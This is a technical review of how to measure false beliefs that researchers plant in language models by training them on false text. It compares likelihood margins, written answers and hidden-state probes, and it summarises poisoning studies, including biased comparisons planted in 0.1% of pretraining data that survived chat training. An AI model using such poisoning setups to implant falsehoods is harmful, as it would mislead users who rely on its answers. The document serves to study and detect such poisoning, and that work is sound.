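The values in the right-hand column stay flat, rise steeply, then flatten again, like the curves Churina and colleagues describe. The change is even more abrupt for a single fact, because its mark has to change all at once.

The published continuous scores are for the 3-billion-parameter model, at three checkpoints for each share of false text. They measure the average difference between the first-token logits of the true and false answers at the last layer. With 100% false text, the average was 0.5 at step 100, −4.8 at step 1,161 and −7.3 at step 11,610. About two thirds of the fall took place in the first tenth of training, so the margins moved quickly and thresholding can't be the whole explanation. But the average was already close to zero at step 100, so even a modest further fall would have reversed many preferences.

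With 50% false text, the average was −0.6 about halfway through training and −1.5 at the end, which looks more like a gradual change than a sudden one.

None of this establishes what happens to individual facts. Three checkpoints are too few to distinguish a jump from a steep but smooth curve. An average over 52 questions could also fall smoothly if each question jumped at a different time. Churina and colleagues do describe one question in detail, which asks for the fastest animal and has "cheetah" as the true answer and "tiger" as the false one. Its margin went from about 4.5 to −11.5, but they compare only an early and a late checkpoint. (They also describe the average fall with 100% false text as about 16 logits. That is the size of the cheetah question's fall, whereas the averages fell by only 7.8.)

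Plotting every question's margin at every checkpoint would show whether the model's preference also shifts abruptly. The researchers saved a checkpoint at each tenth of training and extra ones around the first flips, so they may already have the checkpoints they need. Until then, "abrupt" fairly describes the answers, but the evidence for a critical level of exposure inside the model is weak.

#### Averages have a blind spot too

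In the condition with 10% false text, counting wrong answers worked better than averaging margins. The average last-layer difference stayed between about 3 and 4 at all three checkpoints, as though the false text had no effect, but 8% of the model's final answers were false. In the average, the many facts with large margins outweighed the few that flipped.

The same training can shift a model's preference much more on some facts than on others. Churina and colleagues found larger shifts for concrete, frequently mentioned facts than for specialised or time-specific ones, the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity protected a fact. After training on 100% false text, the standard deviation across questions was about 6 logits. A study can show this variation by publishing the margin of each fact, or at least the median and the lowest tenth.

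### Likelihood scores that keep only the winner

Using likelihoods doesn't guarantee a continuous measure, because many studies compute them and then keep only the answer that comes first.

In an early example from 2024, Zhang and colleagues planted biased comparisons in pretraining text. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from the planted dialogues. They then trained the models further as chatbots in the usual way, to see whether the bias would survive. Each of the 100 comparisons had 50 prompts, of which they kept 10 for testing.

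The trained models still favoured the planted side in more of the comparisons than clean models did, for both products and facts. The score only compares the probabilities of two supplied sentences, so the models didn't write what Zhang and colleagues call "model responses" when they report the percentage that favour the planted side. The researchers also print some generated text, including a reply in which the 7-billion-parameter model gives Texas an area of 121,500 square miles and California 126,500. This reply is good evidence that the falsehood could reach a user, but it is a single example, and the main score doesn't measure how often that would happen.

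The score also ignores the size of each preference. If the planted text cut the true sentence's lead from 5 nats to 0.1, the comparison counted as unaffected. If it turned a lead of 0.1 into a deficit of 0.1, the comparison counted as a successful attack. The published results could therefore understate how many comparisons the planted text shifted, or overstate the size of the shifts. The researchers had already computed both probabilities for every pair, so they could have reported the margins without running the models again.

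#### Choosing among six replies

More options make the loss worse. Wu, Li and colleagues studied beliefs about the self rather than false facts in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), but their scoring method would work for either. They trained ten models, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. The reactions in each training set all came from one of six beliefs: that the speaker is worthless, unlovable, incapable, worthy, lovable or capable.

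The researchers tested the models on 96 situations written by clinicians, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. They counted the reply with the highest mean log-probability per token as the model's choice, so the models generated no text. The main results come from 60 of the situations, which ask for things other than the immediate reactions used in training, such as how the speaker copes or explains an event. Averaged over the six beliefs, models chose the reply for the trained belief in 17% of these cases before training and in 31% to 41% afterwards, depending on the model.

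This effect is substantial and appeared in all ten models. But in at least 59% of cases another reply still came first, and those cases add nothing to the final percentage, however much the trained reply gained. Suppose that before training, the reply for "incapable" is the least likely of the six options, with 5% of the probability among them, and the leading reply has 30%. If training raises the "incapable" reply to 27% and the leader drops to 28%, the model's recorded choice doesn't change.

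In a secondary analysis, Wu and colleagues used the weight of every reply rather than only counting which reply the model chose. As expected, training on one belief raised the weight of its own reply. It also raised the weight of the opposite reply relative to other replies of the same positive or negative kind. Training on "incapable", for instance, tended to raise "capable" relative to "worthy" and "lovable". This relative increase was 0.17 on a log scale, or about 19%, and appeared in all ten models. A count of choices could easily miss it, because a reply that gains 19% in relative weight while the model becomes more negative overall will seldom finish first. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, so the finding is less secure than the main one.

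They also used probabilities to test behaviour, by adding "I don't know" as an option to multiple-choice questions and measuring its share of the probability. On 389 questions that two versions of Llama 3.1 8B both answered correctly without this option, the share averaged 9.8% in the version trained on "incapable" reactions and 3.1% in the version trained on "capable" ones. The paper's abstract describes the "incapable" models as about three to six times as likely to answer "I don't know". That is a fair reading of the probabilities, but an option with an average share of 10% was probably the top answer on few questions. If so, counting top answers would have made the effect look much smaller.

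### Large shifts that may never matter

The margin is so sensitive that it can change substantially with little effect on the answers a model generates. If training raises the probability of a false answer from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, its log-probability rises by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Even then, a user would need about 69,000 sampled answers for an even chance of seeing it at least once. If the margin instead falls by 6.9 nats from +3.45 to −3.45, the false answer's share of the two answers' combined probability rises from 3% to 97%.

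The reason is that a nat has a different effect on the share at different points on the scale. If *r* is the false answer's two-candidate preference, the rate at which it changes with the margin is

$$\left|\frac{dr}{dm}\right|=r(1-r)$$

At *r* = 0.5, this is 0.25, so a fall of one nat adds roughly 25 percentage points to the false answer's share. At *r* = 10⁻⁵, the same fall adds less than 0.002 of a percentage point.

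This applies even to the passing capitals in Tian and Rizoiu's experiment. Their margin fell by 18.25 nats, but the first 14 nats raised the false capital's share only from one in 100 million to about 1%. The last 4.25 nats raised it from there to 46%. If training had stopped after the first 14 nats, the margin would have shifted hugely, but the model's answers would hardly have changed.

A large shift can be good evidence that false text affected the model, provided that a matched control doesn't show the same shift, since tiny probabilities can move by several nats for many reasons. But it is poor evidence that the model will soon start giving the false answer. A study that reports a change in nats should also give the false answer's probability before and after training, because a rise of 6.9 nats could describe a false answer that no user will ever see or one that has almost completely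 replaced the true one.

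## When the likelihood score and the written answer disagree

A model can give the true answer a higher likelihood than the false one and still generate the false one when it responds to users. The likelihood score may still be correct, because it measures how likely an answer is at a position the researcher chose, where the model may rarely put its answer.

Suppose a chat model has had further training on statements that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and someone asks it for the capital. With invented numbers, its replies might look like this:

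| How the reply begins | Share of replies | Next word is "Canberra" | Next word is "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly with a city | 2% | 60% | 40% |
| "The capital of Australia is" | 90% | 30% | 68% |
| With a refusal or a remark that leads to no city | 8% | – | – |

A probe that scores each city as the first word of the reply compares 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012 with 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008, and favours Canberra by 0.41 nats. But a user would see Sydney in 62% of replies and Canberra in 28%. The rate at which an answer *a* appears is a sum over every opening *o*:

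$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,o)$$

The probe used only the first row of the table. Scoring the cities after "The capital of Australia is" would have given a margin of −0.82 nats, which agrees with the replies. Training on false sentences of that form could plausibly produce this pattern, because it most directly changes what the model predicts after those words.

### Openings, refusals and hedges

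Real models often begin with words that belong to neither answer. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, studied the first meaningful token of replies to maths problems, which is usually an opener such as "First", "Let" or "To". For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of school word problems, the most probable opener had an average probability of 65%, and the 20th most probable had 0.0013%. The model solved 87.7% of the problems when forced to start with the most probable opener and 85.4% when forced to start with the 20th. The first token's probability therefore reflects habits of phrasing much more than the chance of a correct answer. Training a model for chat may strengthen these habits, since the chat version of Gemma 4 31B concentrated its probability on a single opener, while the base version spread it more widely.

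A probe that compares two candidate answers always produces a preference between them, even if the model would refuse the question or write something irrelevant. Tian and Rizoiu found an extreme case in a copy of Gemma 2 9B that they had trained on true statements about capitals. The model had to answer with the letter of the group of cities that contained a country's capital. On 192 prompts that also supplied the relevant fact, the correct letter always had the higher likelihood, but the model wrote a valid and correct letter only 109 times. Its invalid replies on the wider task repeated a passage from the training text.

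Hedged replies are harder to classify. In *Beyond Probabilities*, Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024) describe a model that was asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. It chose the option saying that you can't, then explained that dogs of any age can be trained. Scoring the option letters favoured "yes", which matches the explanation, while scoring the full text of the options favoured "you can't", which matches the option the model chose.

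### The multiple-choice evidence from 2024

Three papers in 2024 measured how often the likelihood score and the written answer disagree. All three used multiple-choice questions, for which researchers commonly take the option letter with the highest first-token probability as the model's answer.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared this letter with the option that the model chose in its written reply. They tested six chat models on MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 academic subjects, and on 414 survey questions about public issues. A classifier with 99% accuracy on annotated replies identified the written choices. The sequel, by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, added Gemma 7B. These are the MMLU results when the prompt asked for a single letter:

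| Model | Replies that didn't match the first-token choice | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy of first-token choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 50.8% | 30.2% |

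The likelihood score and the written answer can disagree on many questions even when their average accuracies are similar. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the two accuracies differ by less than a percentage point, but more than one answer in seven changed with the method.

On the survey questions, the mismatch rate for Llama 2 7B reached 66.2%. Refusals explained much of this, since the model declined to answer about half of the questions. It also refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, but the first-token method still recorded an answer letter for each one. Conversational openings such as "Sure" caused further mismatches.

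The prompt also contributed to the mismatch. Stricter instructions about the format usually reduced the mismatch but didn't remove it. Adding an example that ended in "Answer: C" made it worse for five of the six models. With that example, the first-token method recorded "C" for about 85% of Llama 2 70B's answers to the survey questions, while the model's written choices were spread more evenly.

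Part of the problem is that the answer letter can come after the first token. Llama 2 always began with a space, and Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:". In a follow-up study, the researchers also measured likelihoods at the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. This made the likelihood choices slightly more stable when the question or the order of the options changed, but the written answers were still more stable.

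Lyu and colleagues tested ten models on benchmarks that included TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. TruthfulQA is the closest of these benchmarks to a test for false beliefs. The chat version of Llama 2 70B had some of the best agreement between methods, but its accuracy on TruthfulQA was 55.6% when it wrote its answers and 35.8% when scored by the likelihood of the option letters. Scoring the likelihood of the options' full text gave 34.6%. A researcher who used either likelihood score would have attributed far more false beliefs to this model than one who read its written answers.

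### Larger and newer models

These mismatch rates are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small or weak by current standards and the rate fell with size within the Llama 2 family. Later work also suggests that answers become more consistent as models improve. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compared the option a model picks with its answers to the same question in other formats, such as eliminating wrong options or dividing weight among all the options. Answers were more consistent for larger models and for models that reasoned before answering. But these are all written answers, so the result doesn't show that a model's likelihoods agree with its text.

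The most extensive recent comparison finds a gap that grows with size. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tested 95 open-weight models, with 0.1 billion to 104 billion parameters, on 88,910 multiple-choice questions. They had another model turn every option into a plain statement, then scored each statement alone by its perplexity:

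$$\mathrm{PPL}(s)=\exp\left(-\frac{L(s)}{|s|}\right)$$

Perplexity is the per-token mean log-probability in another form, and the statement with the lowest perplexity counts as the model's choice. The researchers also showed the models the question and options and asked for an answer. Small models were often more accurate on the statements than in their written answers. As model size increased, the accuracy of written answers rose steeply and overtook accuracy on the statements, which improved only slowly. With chat training, this happened at smaller sizes. For most models, the two lowest perplexities were almost the same.

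Bondielli and colleagues interpret this as evidence that chat training mainly improves how a model turns its preferences into answers. In a control on 51 models, they kept the question and options in the prompt and scored the options by likelihood. Accuracy rose with model size in much the same way as it did for written answers. This suggests a simpler explanation, that the gap comes largely from what the prompt contained and less from measuring probabilities instead of reading text.

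When a large model assigns lower perplexity to a false statement than to the true one, that is weak evidence of a false belief, because the model may well choose the true answer when asked. Better evidence would be that the model favors false statements in this way more often than a matched control does.

Bondielli and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. For these models, where in the output the answer is scored matters even more.

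### Reasoning before the answer

In a reasoning model, the opening can be thousands of tokens long. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) finds the probability of an answer with the same kind of sum over openings, where each opening is a passage of reasoning the model might produce.

A researcher can skip the reasoning and score the answer straight after the question. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) points out that the resulting score is a different quantity from this sum. It measures the model's preference when it can't reason first. The score can still help detect what training changed, but it may not match the answers users get.

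Tian and Rizoiu show how large the difference can be, with ordinary models that wrote just one intermediate step. They asked three falsely trained 1.5-billion-parameter models 231 questions about countries, such as which currency a country uses. When a model gave only the answer, it gave the one that fitted the false capital once. When it had to name the capital first, this happened 63 times. One model answered that Chile uses the Chilean peso, but when it named the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then "Euro". A probe on the currency alone would probably have found nothing wrong. (The two formats also differed in wording and in the length they allowed, so the extra step may not explain the whole difference.)

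The alternative is to let the model reason and then score the answers. This shows how strongly one particular passage of reasoning supports each answer. Suppose 70% of a model's reasoning leads towards Canberra and leaves Sydney with a probability of 0.01, while the other 30% leads towards Sydney and leaves it with 0.98. In both cases, Canberra has the rest. A single run gives one of two extreme scores, but the model answers "Sydney" in 30% of runs:

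$$0.7\times0.01+0.3\times0.98=0.301$$

Averaging over many runs recovers this rate, provided the researcher averages probabilities rather than margins. The margin is 4.60 nats after the first kind of reasoning and −3.89 after the second, and it averages 2.05 nats across runs. That average corresponds to odds of nearly 8:1 in favour of Canberra, but the actual odds are about 2.3:1.

Sun and Zhang's method also saves little work in this case, because reading probabilities instead of recording each run's answer reduces the variance by only 6%.

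A researcher can use the method in *STEP* (2026) to find where in the reasoning a model starts to favour an answer. The method cuts the finished reasoning off after each step, adds a short request for the answer and measures the probability of every option. For a planted falsehood, this could show whether the model favours the truth at first and reasons its way to the false answer, or favours the falsehood throughout. The early probabilities reflect how the model would answer if it had to stop there, which it normally doesn't.

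Reasoning also makes the final probabilities more extreme, including for wrong answers. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models, including GPT-4o, the MMLU questions with and without step-by-step reasoning. All seven gave their chosen option a higher average probability after reasoning, and the increase was larger when the option was wrong. Calibration error, the typical gap between a model's probabilities and its accuracy, rose in every model even on questions where the model chose the same option both times. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.06 to 0.21 on those questions.

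A likely reason is that the reasoning has often reached an answer before the point where the researcher scores the likelihoods. A margin of 5 nats after reasoning therefore can't be compared with a margin of 5 nats before it, because the later margin may reflect little more than consistency with what the model has just written.

### One dataset, tested both ways

The studies discussed so far used questions with a fixed list of options, which makes the likelihood score and the written answer more likely to agree. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, made the fullest comparison with free text. They studied misgendering, where a model refers to someone with the wrong pronoun. They built a second version of each of three existing datasets so that they could test each one by both probability and generation, and ran six models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral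 families.

Two of the datasets, MISGENDERED and RUFF, contain texts with a gap where a pronoun belongs. One example states that Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyrs. For the probability test, the researchers filled the gap with forms of "he", "she", "they" and "xe" in turn and checked which made the whole text most probable. For the generation test, they cut the text off before the gap and had the model continue it five times. The third dataset, TANGO, already consisted of texts for models to continue. To make a probability test from it, the researchers took a model's own continuation, cut it so that it contained only one pronoun, and replaced that pronoun with a gap.

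The two methods gave conflicting verdicts on 20.2% of items, and on 24.2% of those with "xe". Agreement on four items in five may sound respectable, but it can occur when two tests are unrelated. Suppose that 1,000 items give these results:

| | Generation correct | Generation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probability test correct | 798 | 152 |
| Probability test wrong | 42 | 8 |

The tests agree on 806 items. But the probability test marks 95% of items correct and the generation test 84%, so two unrelated tests with these pass rates would agree on 0.95 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 0.16 = 80.6% of items anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ expected by chance:

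$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, as in this example. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no results. If *n*₁₁ and *n*₀₀ are the numbers of items that both tests mark correct and wrong, and *n*₁₀ and *n*₀₁ are the two kinds of conflict, then

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$$

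It runs from −1 to 1 and is also 0 here.

On MISGENDERED, both statistics were close to zero for every model and pronoun, with the MCC between −0.05 and 0.18. Whether a model passed the probability test on an item barely predicted whether it would use the right pronoun when it wrote freely. Results on RUFF were similar. On TANGO, the MCC was between 0.40 and 0.76, a moderate to strong association.

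Subramonian and colleagues infer that the models would rarely write the ready-made sentences in MISGENDERED and RUFF. The result for TANGO fits this, since its gaps came from text that the models had written. But the test's design produces some of that agreement, because the model had already chosen a pronoun at each gap and continued the sentence accordingly, so the same pronoun would tend to score well.

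The generation tests were also flawed. They graded each continuation by its first pronoun, which might refer to someone else, and missed errors later in the text. Two of the researchers read 2,400 continuations and found that the models often avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name. Some called Elizabeth a girl after the prompt had given Elizabeth's pronouns as he/him/his, which a pronoun test can't detect. Some of the 20.2% must therefore come from grading errors, and a better grader might raise or lower the figure.

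The prompts in this study state the correct pronoun, so the study tests whether models follow information they have just received. A false belief about a capital city comes from training, so the likelihood score and the written answer could easily disagree at a different rate. The warning about chance agreement still applies, because most models get most facts right. A study that reports 90% agreement between a likelihood probe and written answers should also report kappa or the MCC.

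### False assertions when the truth scores higher

The most direct evidence on planted falsehoods comes from one of Tian and Rizoiu's smaller experiments, which compared the likelihoods of the true and false capitals with the model's written reply to the same query. The model sometimes gave the false capital in its reply even though the true one scored higher, but the reverse never happened.

| Model | False assertions despite a higher score for the truth | True assertions despite a higher score for the falsehood |
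|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who relied on the likelihoods would have missed ten of Llama's 17 false assertions. The opposite happened in the run described earlier, where the false answer's probability rose but the models never wrote it.

Tian and Rizoiu conclude that a likelihood preference for the truth can hide a false assertion, but not the reverse. The evidence for the second half is thin. It rests on three models with one training run each and the same 12 facts, and the models had few opportunities to show the reverse. Llama and Gemma asserted the false capital in 40 of their 48 replies to two kinds of prompt, which leaves at most eight true assertions. Seeing no reversals in eight tries is compatible with a rate of about 30%. (Qwen gave true descriptions of all 12 capitals when asked for a sentence, so it may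 have added some opportunities.)

The form of Llama's replies may explain why the disagreements ran in this direction. When the researchers asked Llama for a city, they found one false answer in 12 if they counted only bare city names, and six if they also accepted full sentences. Llama was therefore mostly stating the falsehood in sentences, as in its training text, while the probe compared city names. This resembles the invented example about Sydney, where the bare name and the sentence favour different cities. If this explanation is right, training on bare question-and-answer pairs and probing with full sentences could produce disagreement in the other direction.

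### Likely answers and correct answers

Even when a likelihood score reflects what a model writes, the more likely of two answers may not be the correct one. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) compared the log-probability of each complete reply with whether it was correct. They tested models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on six benchmarks covering maths, code, medicine and other subjects.

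Across the questions in a benchmark, chat models' more probable replies were usually more often correct, and this relationship was strongest in maths. But among 32 replies to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness was centred on zero, positive for some questions and negative for others. Only the maths benchmark had a positive average correlation. Weighting replies by their probability in a vote usually gave worse results than counting them equally.

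Differences in question difficulty can produce this pattern. Suppose a model's replies to an easy question have log-probabilities of −10 and −12 and are both correct, while its replies to a hard question have −40 and −42 and are both wrong. Probability then separates the two questions perfectly, but it doesn't help choose between the two replies to either question.

A false-belief test compares two answers to the same question, so the weaker result is the relevant one. Even if a model's likelihoods are higher on questions it gets right, they may not distinguish a true answer from a false one to the same question. The correlation across questions also tended to be stronger where the model was more accurate, so it is little help on a topic where someone has deliberately trained the model to be wrong.

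The finding probably applies less to short answers than to long ones. Zenn and Geiping scored whole replies of up to 3,072 tokens, where the probability depends heavily on wording and working that have nothing to do with the final answer. Two city names in the same position differ much less in these ways than a true paragraph and a false one do.

### What users see and what lies behind it

Some researchers conclude that tests should look at written text. Lyu and colleagues argue that people ask open questions and read the replies, while a probability test restricts the model to answers that someone else supplied. On this view, a model fails if it writes the falsehood, even if it ranks the truth first. Subramonian and colleagues instead advise matching the test to how people will use the model. For example, some systems use language models to rank existing texts, and users of those systems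 depend on the likelihoods.

The opposing view is that a written answer is a noisy sample from the distribution researchers want to know about. As Arzhantsev and colleagues put it, a single reply shows one line of reasoning and doesn't reveal the total support an answer has from all the other lines. Generated answers can also vary more with irrelevant changes to the prompt. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B the same multiple-choice questions while telling it that it was, for instance, a woman or a migrant. Its accuracy had an average standard deviation of 0.020 with generated answers and 0.013 with likelihoods.

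*Look at the Text* found the reverse. Written answers changed less than likelihood scores when the researchers introduced typos or shuffled the options. The two results are compatible if a likelihood score's stability depends on whether the model would write the scored text. In *Look at the Text*, written answers had the largest stability advantage in the models whose likelihood scores and written answers disagreed most often. For Mistral 7B v0.2, which nearly always began its answer with a letter as asked, the two methods were about equally stable.

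Both views are partly right, and a researcher with access to the probabilities can accommodate most of each by using Sun and Zhang's method, which scores the candidate answers within text that the model wrote itself. Replies that never reach an answer go into a separate count. If the method's conditions hold and the list of wordings is complete, the score and the text can disagree only by chance.

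## Facts a model can recognise but does not produce

A likelihood score and a written answer both depend on how readily the model would write an answer, so they can agree and still miss part of what it has learned. People often fail to recall a name they would recognise on a list, and something similar happens in language models, so it helps to separate three abilities.

A model produces the capital of Australia if it writes "Canberra" when asked. It ranks the candidates correctly if it gives Canberra a higher score than Sydney when a researcher supplies both. It judges them correctly if it accepts Canberra and rejects Sydney when asked about each city separately. Ranking needs only the right order, while judging also needs a cut-off δ that falls between the two scores:

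$$\text{ranking: } S(\text{Canberra})>S(\text{Sydney})\qquad\text{judging: } S(\text{Canberra})>\delta>S(\text{Sydney})$$

A likelihood probe tests ranking, using the model's probability of producing each answer as the score *S*. P(True) is the probability the model gives the word "True" when asked to check a supplied answer, and it can be used for either ranking or judging.

### Answers that never appear in 1,000 samples

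Gekhman and colleagues compared several ways of scoring answers about the same facts. They measure knowledge as the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Because this measure works with any score, they can test whether a model's internal computations rank answers better than its output probabilities do. If the internal score ranks answers better than every output score, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

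The internal score comes from a simple linear classifier trained to tell from a model's hidden states whether an answer is correct. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that a layer of the model computes for each token.

The researchers put about 1,700 questions to each of three models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The questions asked whom someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product, or which label represented a musician. Each question has one right answer that is hard to guess. For each question, the researchers drew 1,000 answers at a temperature of 1, added the greedy answer, and had another model grade them all. For 64% of questions, the reference answer never came up, so they added it by hand.

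One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's scores for six of the candidates were:

| Answer | Correct | String probability | Per-token version | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
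| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

P(True) ranks Volvo Buses above BMW, and the classifier ranks every pair correctly. However, a likelihood probe that compared "Volvo" with "BMW" would favour BMW by 4.15 nats, which looks like a firm false belief. The table also shows that a method can rank answers correctly but still misjudge them individually. With a cut-off of 0.5, P(True) would accept four of the six answers, two of them wrong, and the classifier would reject all six.

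The classifier ranked more pairs correctly than any output score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average lead over the best output score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These percentages are relative, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. P(True) was the best output score in every combination, and for Llama it scored closer to the classifier than to string probability.

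For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the hand-added true answer above every wrong one, although the true answer was not among the samples. Under stricter conditions, including a string probability below 1%, this fell to 7.2%. An answer missing from 1,000 samples could still have a probability of up to 0.3%, so the model may still produce such answers very rarely. Greedy decoding answered 21% of the questions correctly, averaged over the three models. Letting the classifier choose among the samples raised this to 24%, and adding the missing true answers to the list raised it to 32%.

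When a model has been trained on a planted falsehood, a likelihood probe can also miss what the model knows. If the false training has made "Canberra" very improbable, the probe shows that the model will rarely write it, but the model may still recognise it as the right answer. A researcher with access to the model's token probabilities can check this with little extra effort using P(True).

### What the classifier may have learned

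The classifier has an advantage over the output scores because the researchers trained it on labelled examples. It may have learned to do the task on its own, or to use clues in the answers. In either case, its better performance would be poor evidence about the model's knowledge.

In *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), GPT-J judged 50.4% of the true and false statements in the CREAK dataset correctly when asked, while a classifier on its hidden states judged 71.0% correctly. But GPT-J had no examples to learn from. After the researchers finetuned a smaller model, GPT2-XL, on correct answers, its answers were more accurate than the classifier's by 4.0 points on CREAK and 6.9 on science questions, but less accurate by 1.7 on a third set. The classifier's confidence matched its accuracy better than the model's did, and cases where the two confidently disagreed were mostly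 rare. Averaging their scores gave better results than the classifier alone in four of six cases, so each seems to capture some information that the other misses.

Gekhman and colleagues designed their study with this objection in mind. They removed facts that overlapped between the training and test questions, and a linear classifier can't infer whom one person married from other people's marriages. They trained mainly on questions the model had answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one to the same question. Otherwise the classifier might have learned only to detect whether the model knew the topic. They also compared answers only within the same question, so a classifier that merely recognised easy questions would not score any better.

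In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on hidden states often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's own text did, even when transferred to a statistic with no labelled data. However, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Know More Than They Show* that classifiers trained on hidden states generalise only across tasks that require the same skill. These classifiers therefore probably do not detect a universal marker of truth.

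These replies address memorised facts well, but clues in the wording less well. Inside-Out took its correct training answers from greedy decoding and its wrong ones from sampling at a temperature of 2, which tends to produce odd text. The classifier could therefore have learned partly to prefer answers that look like ordinary names. It can't simply have learned to prefer probable answers, because it sometimes gave the top rank to an answer the model almost never writes.

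#### A misplaced cut-off

The main recent challenge to hidden knowledge comes from Villuri, Shaik and Doboli's *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026). They asked models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid and half had one altered detail. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered "YES" to all of them. But a classifier on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, meaning that a randomly chosen valid conclusion had a 96.4% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen invalid one.

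Most of that knowledge could be read from the model's output, without access to its hidden states. The "YES" logit minus the "NO" logit was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUC 0.887), but it was above zero for every conclusion, so the model always chose "YES". Moving the cut-off from zero to a value fitted on other arguments raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
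|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the YES–NO logit difference | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the classifier | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

Villuri and colleagues name Inside-Out among the claims they are testing, but a misplaced cut-off can't explain its results. The share of pairs ranked correctly depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same if every score rises by the same amount. The table's rows are a fairer comparison because AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off either. They show a real gap in the smallest model and almost none at 8 billion parameters. But these results come from logic puzzles, where the prompt contains all the information needed. The gap may close more slowly as models grow if the task is to recall a fact, such as an obscure marriage.

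In their other experiment, models had to write the conclusions themselves. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness better than the hidden states did. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the AUC under strict grading was 0.947 for the visible features and 0.818 for the hidden states. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. The one-name answers in Inside-Out contain far fewer clues like these, but a classifier that sees only the answer would be a worthwhile control there too.

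#### Which output score is the rival

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, show that whether a hidden-state probe outperforms the model's own answers depends on how those answers are obtained. They used 50 labelled questions to find a direction in the hidden states that separates correct from incorrect answers, and tested it on 12 models with 1.2 billion to 14.8 billion parameters. On three benchmarks of general knowledge and science, this probe outperformed scoring the likelihood of each answer's text in 34 of 36 cases. But when the model was given lettered options to choose from, its choices outperformed the probe in all 36 cases, by 3.4 to 26.0 points.

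The exception was TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common falsehoods, where the hidden-state direction beat the model's output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. The advantage disappeared in Qwen2.5-14B, one of the larger models. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the outputs of larger models come to match the signal in their hidden states.

Other work also finds that hidden states add little once other available information is fully used. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to output-based information raised the AUC for spotting errors by 0.0016 to 0.0596. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states gave a gain of about 3 percentage points or less over features of the prompt. It also points out that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which a model need not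 represent. However, both results concern telling right answers from wrong ones across many questions, rather than ranking the answers to one question.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes a more direct check, which is to train a second classifier on another model's hidden states to predict the first model's errors. If it does this as well as the original classifier, the original is using features of the question that any model could pick up.

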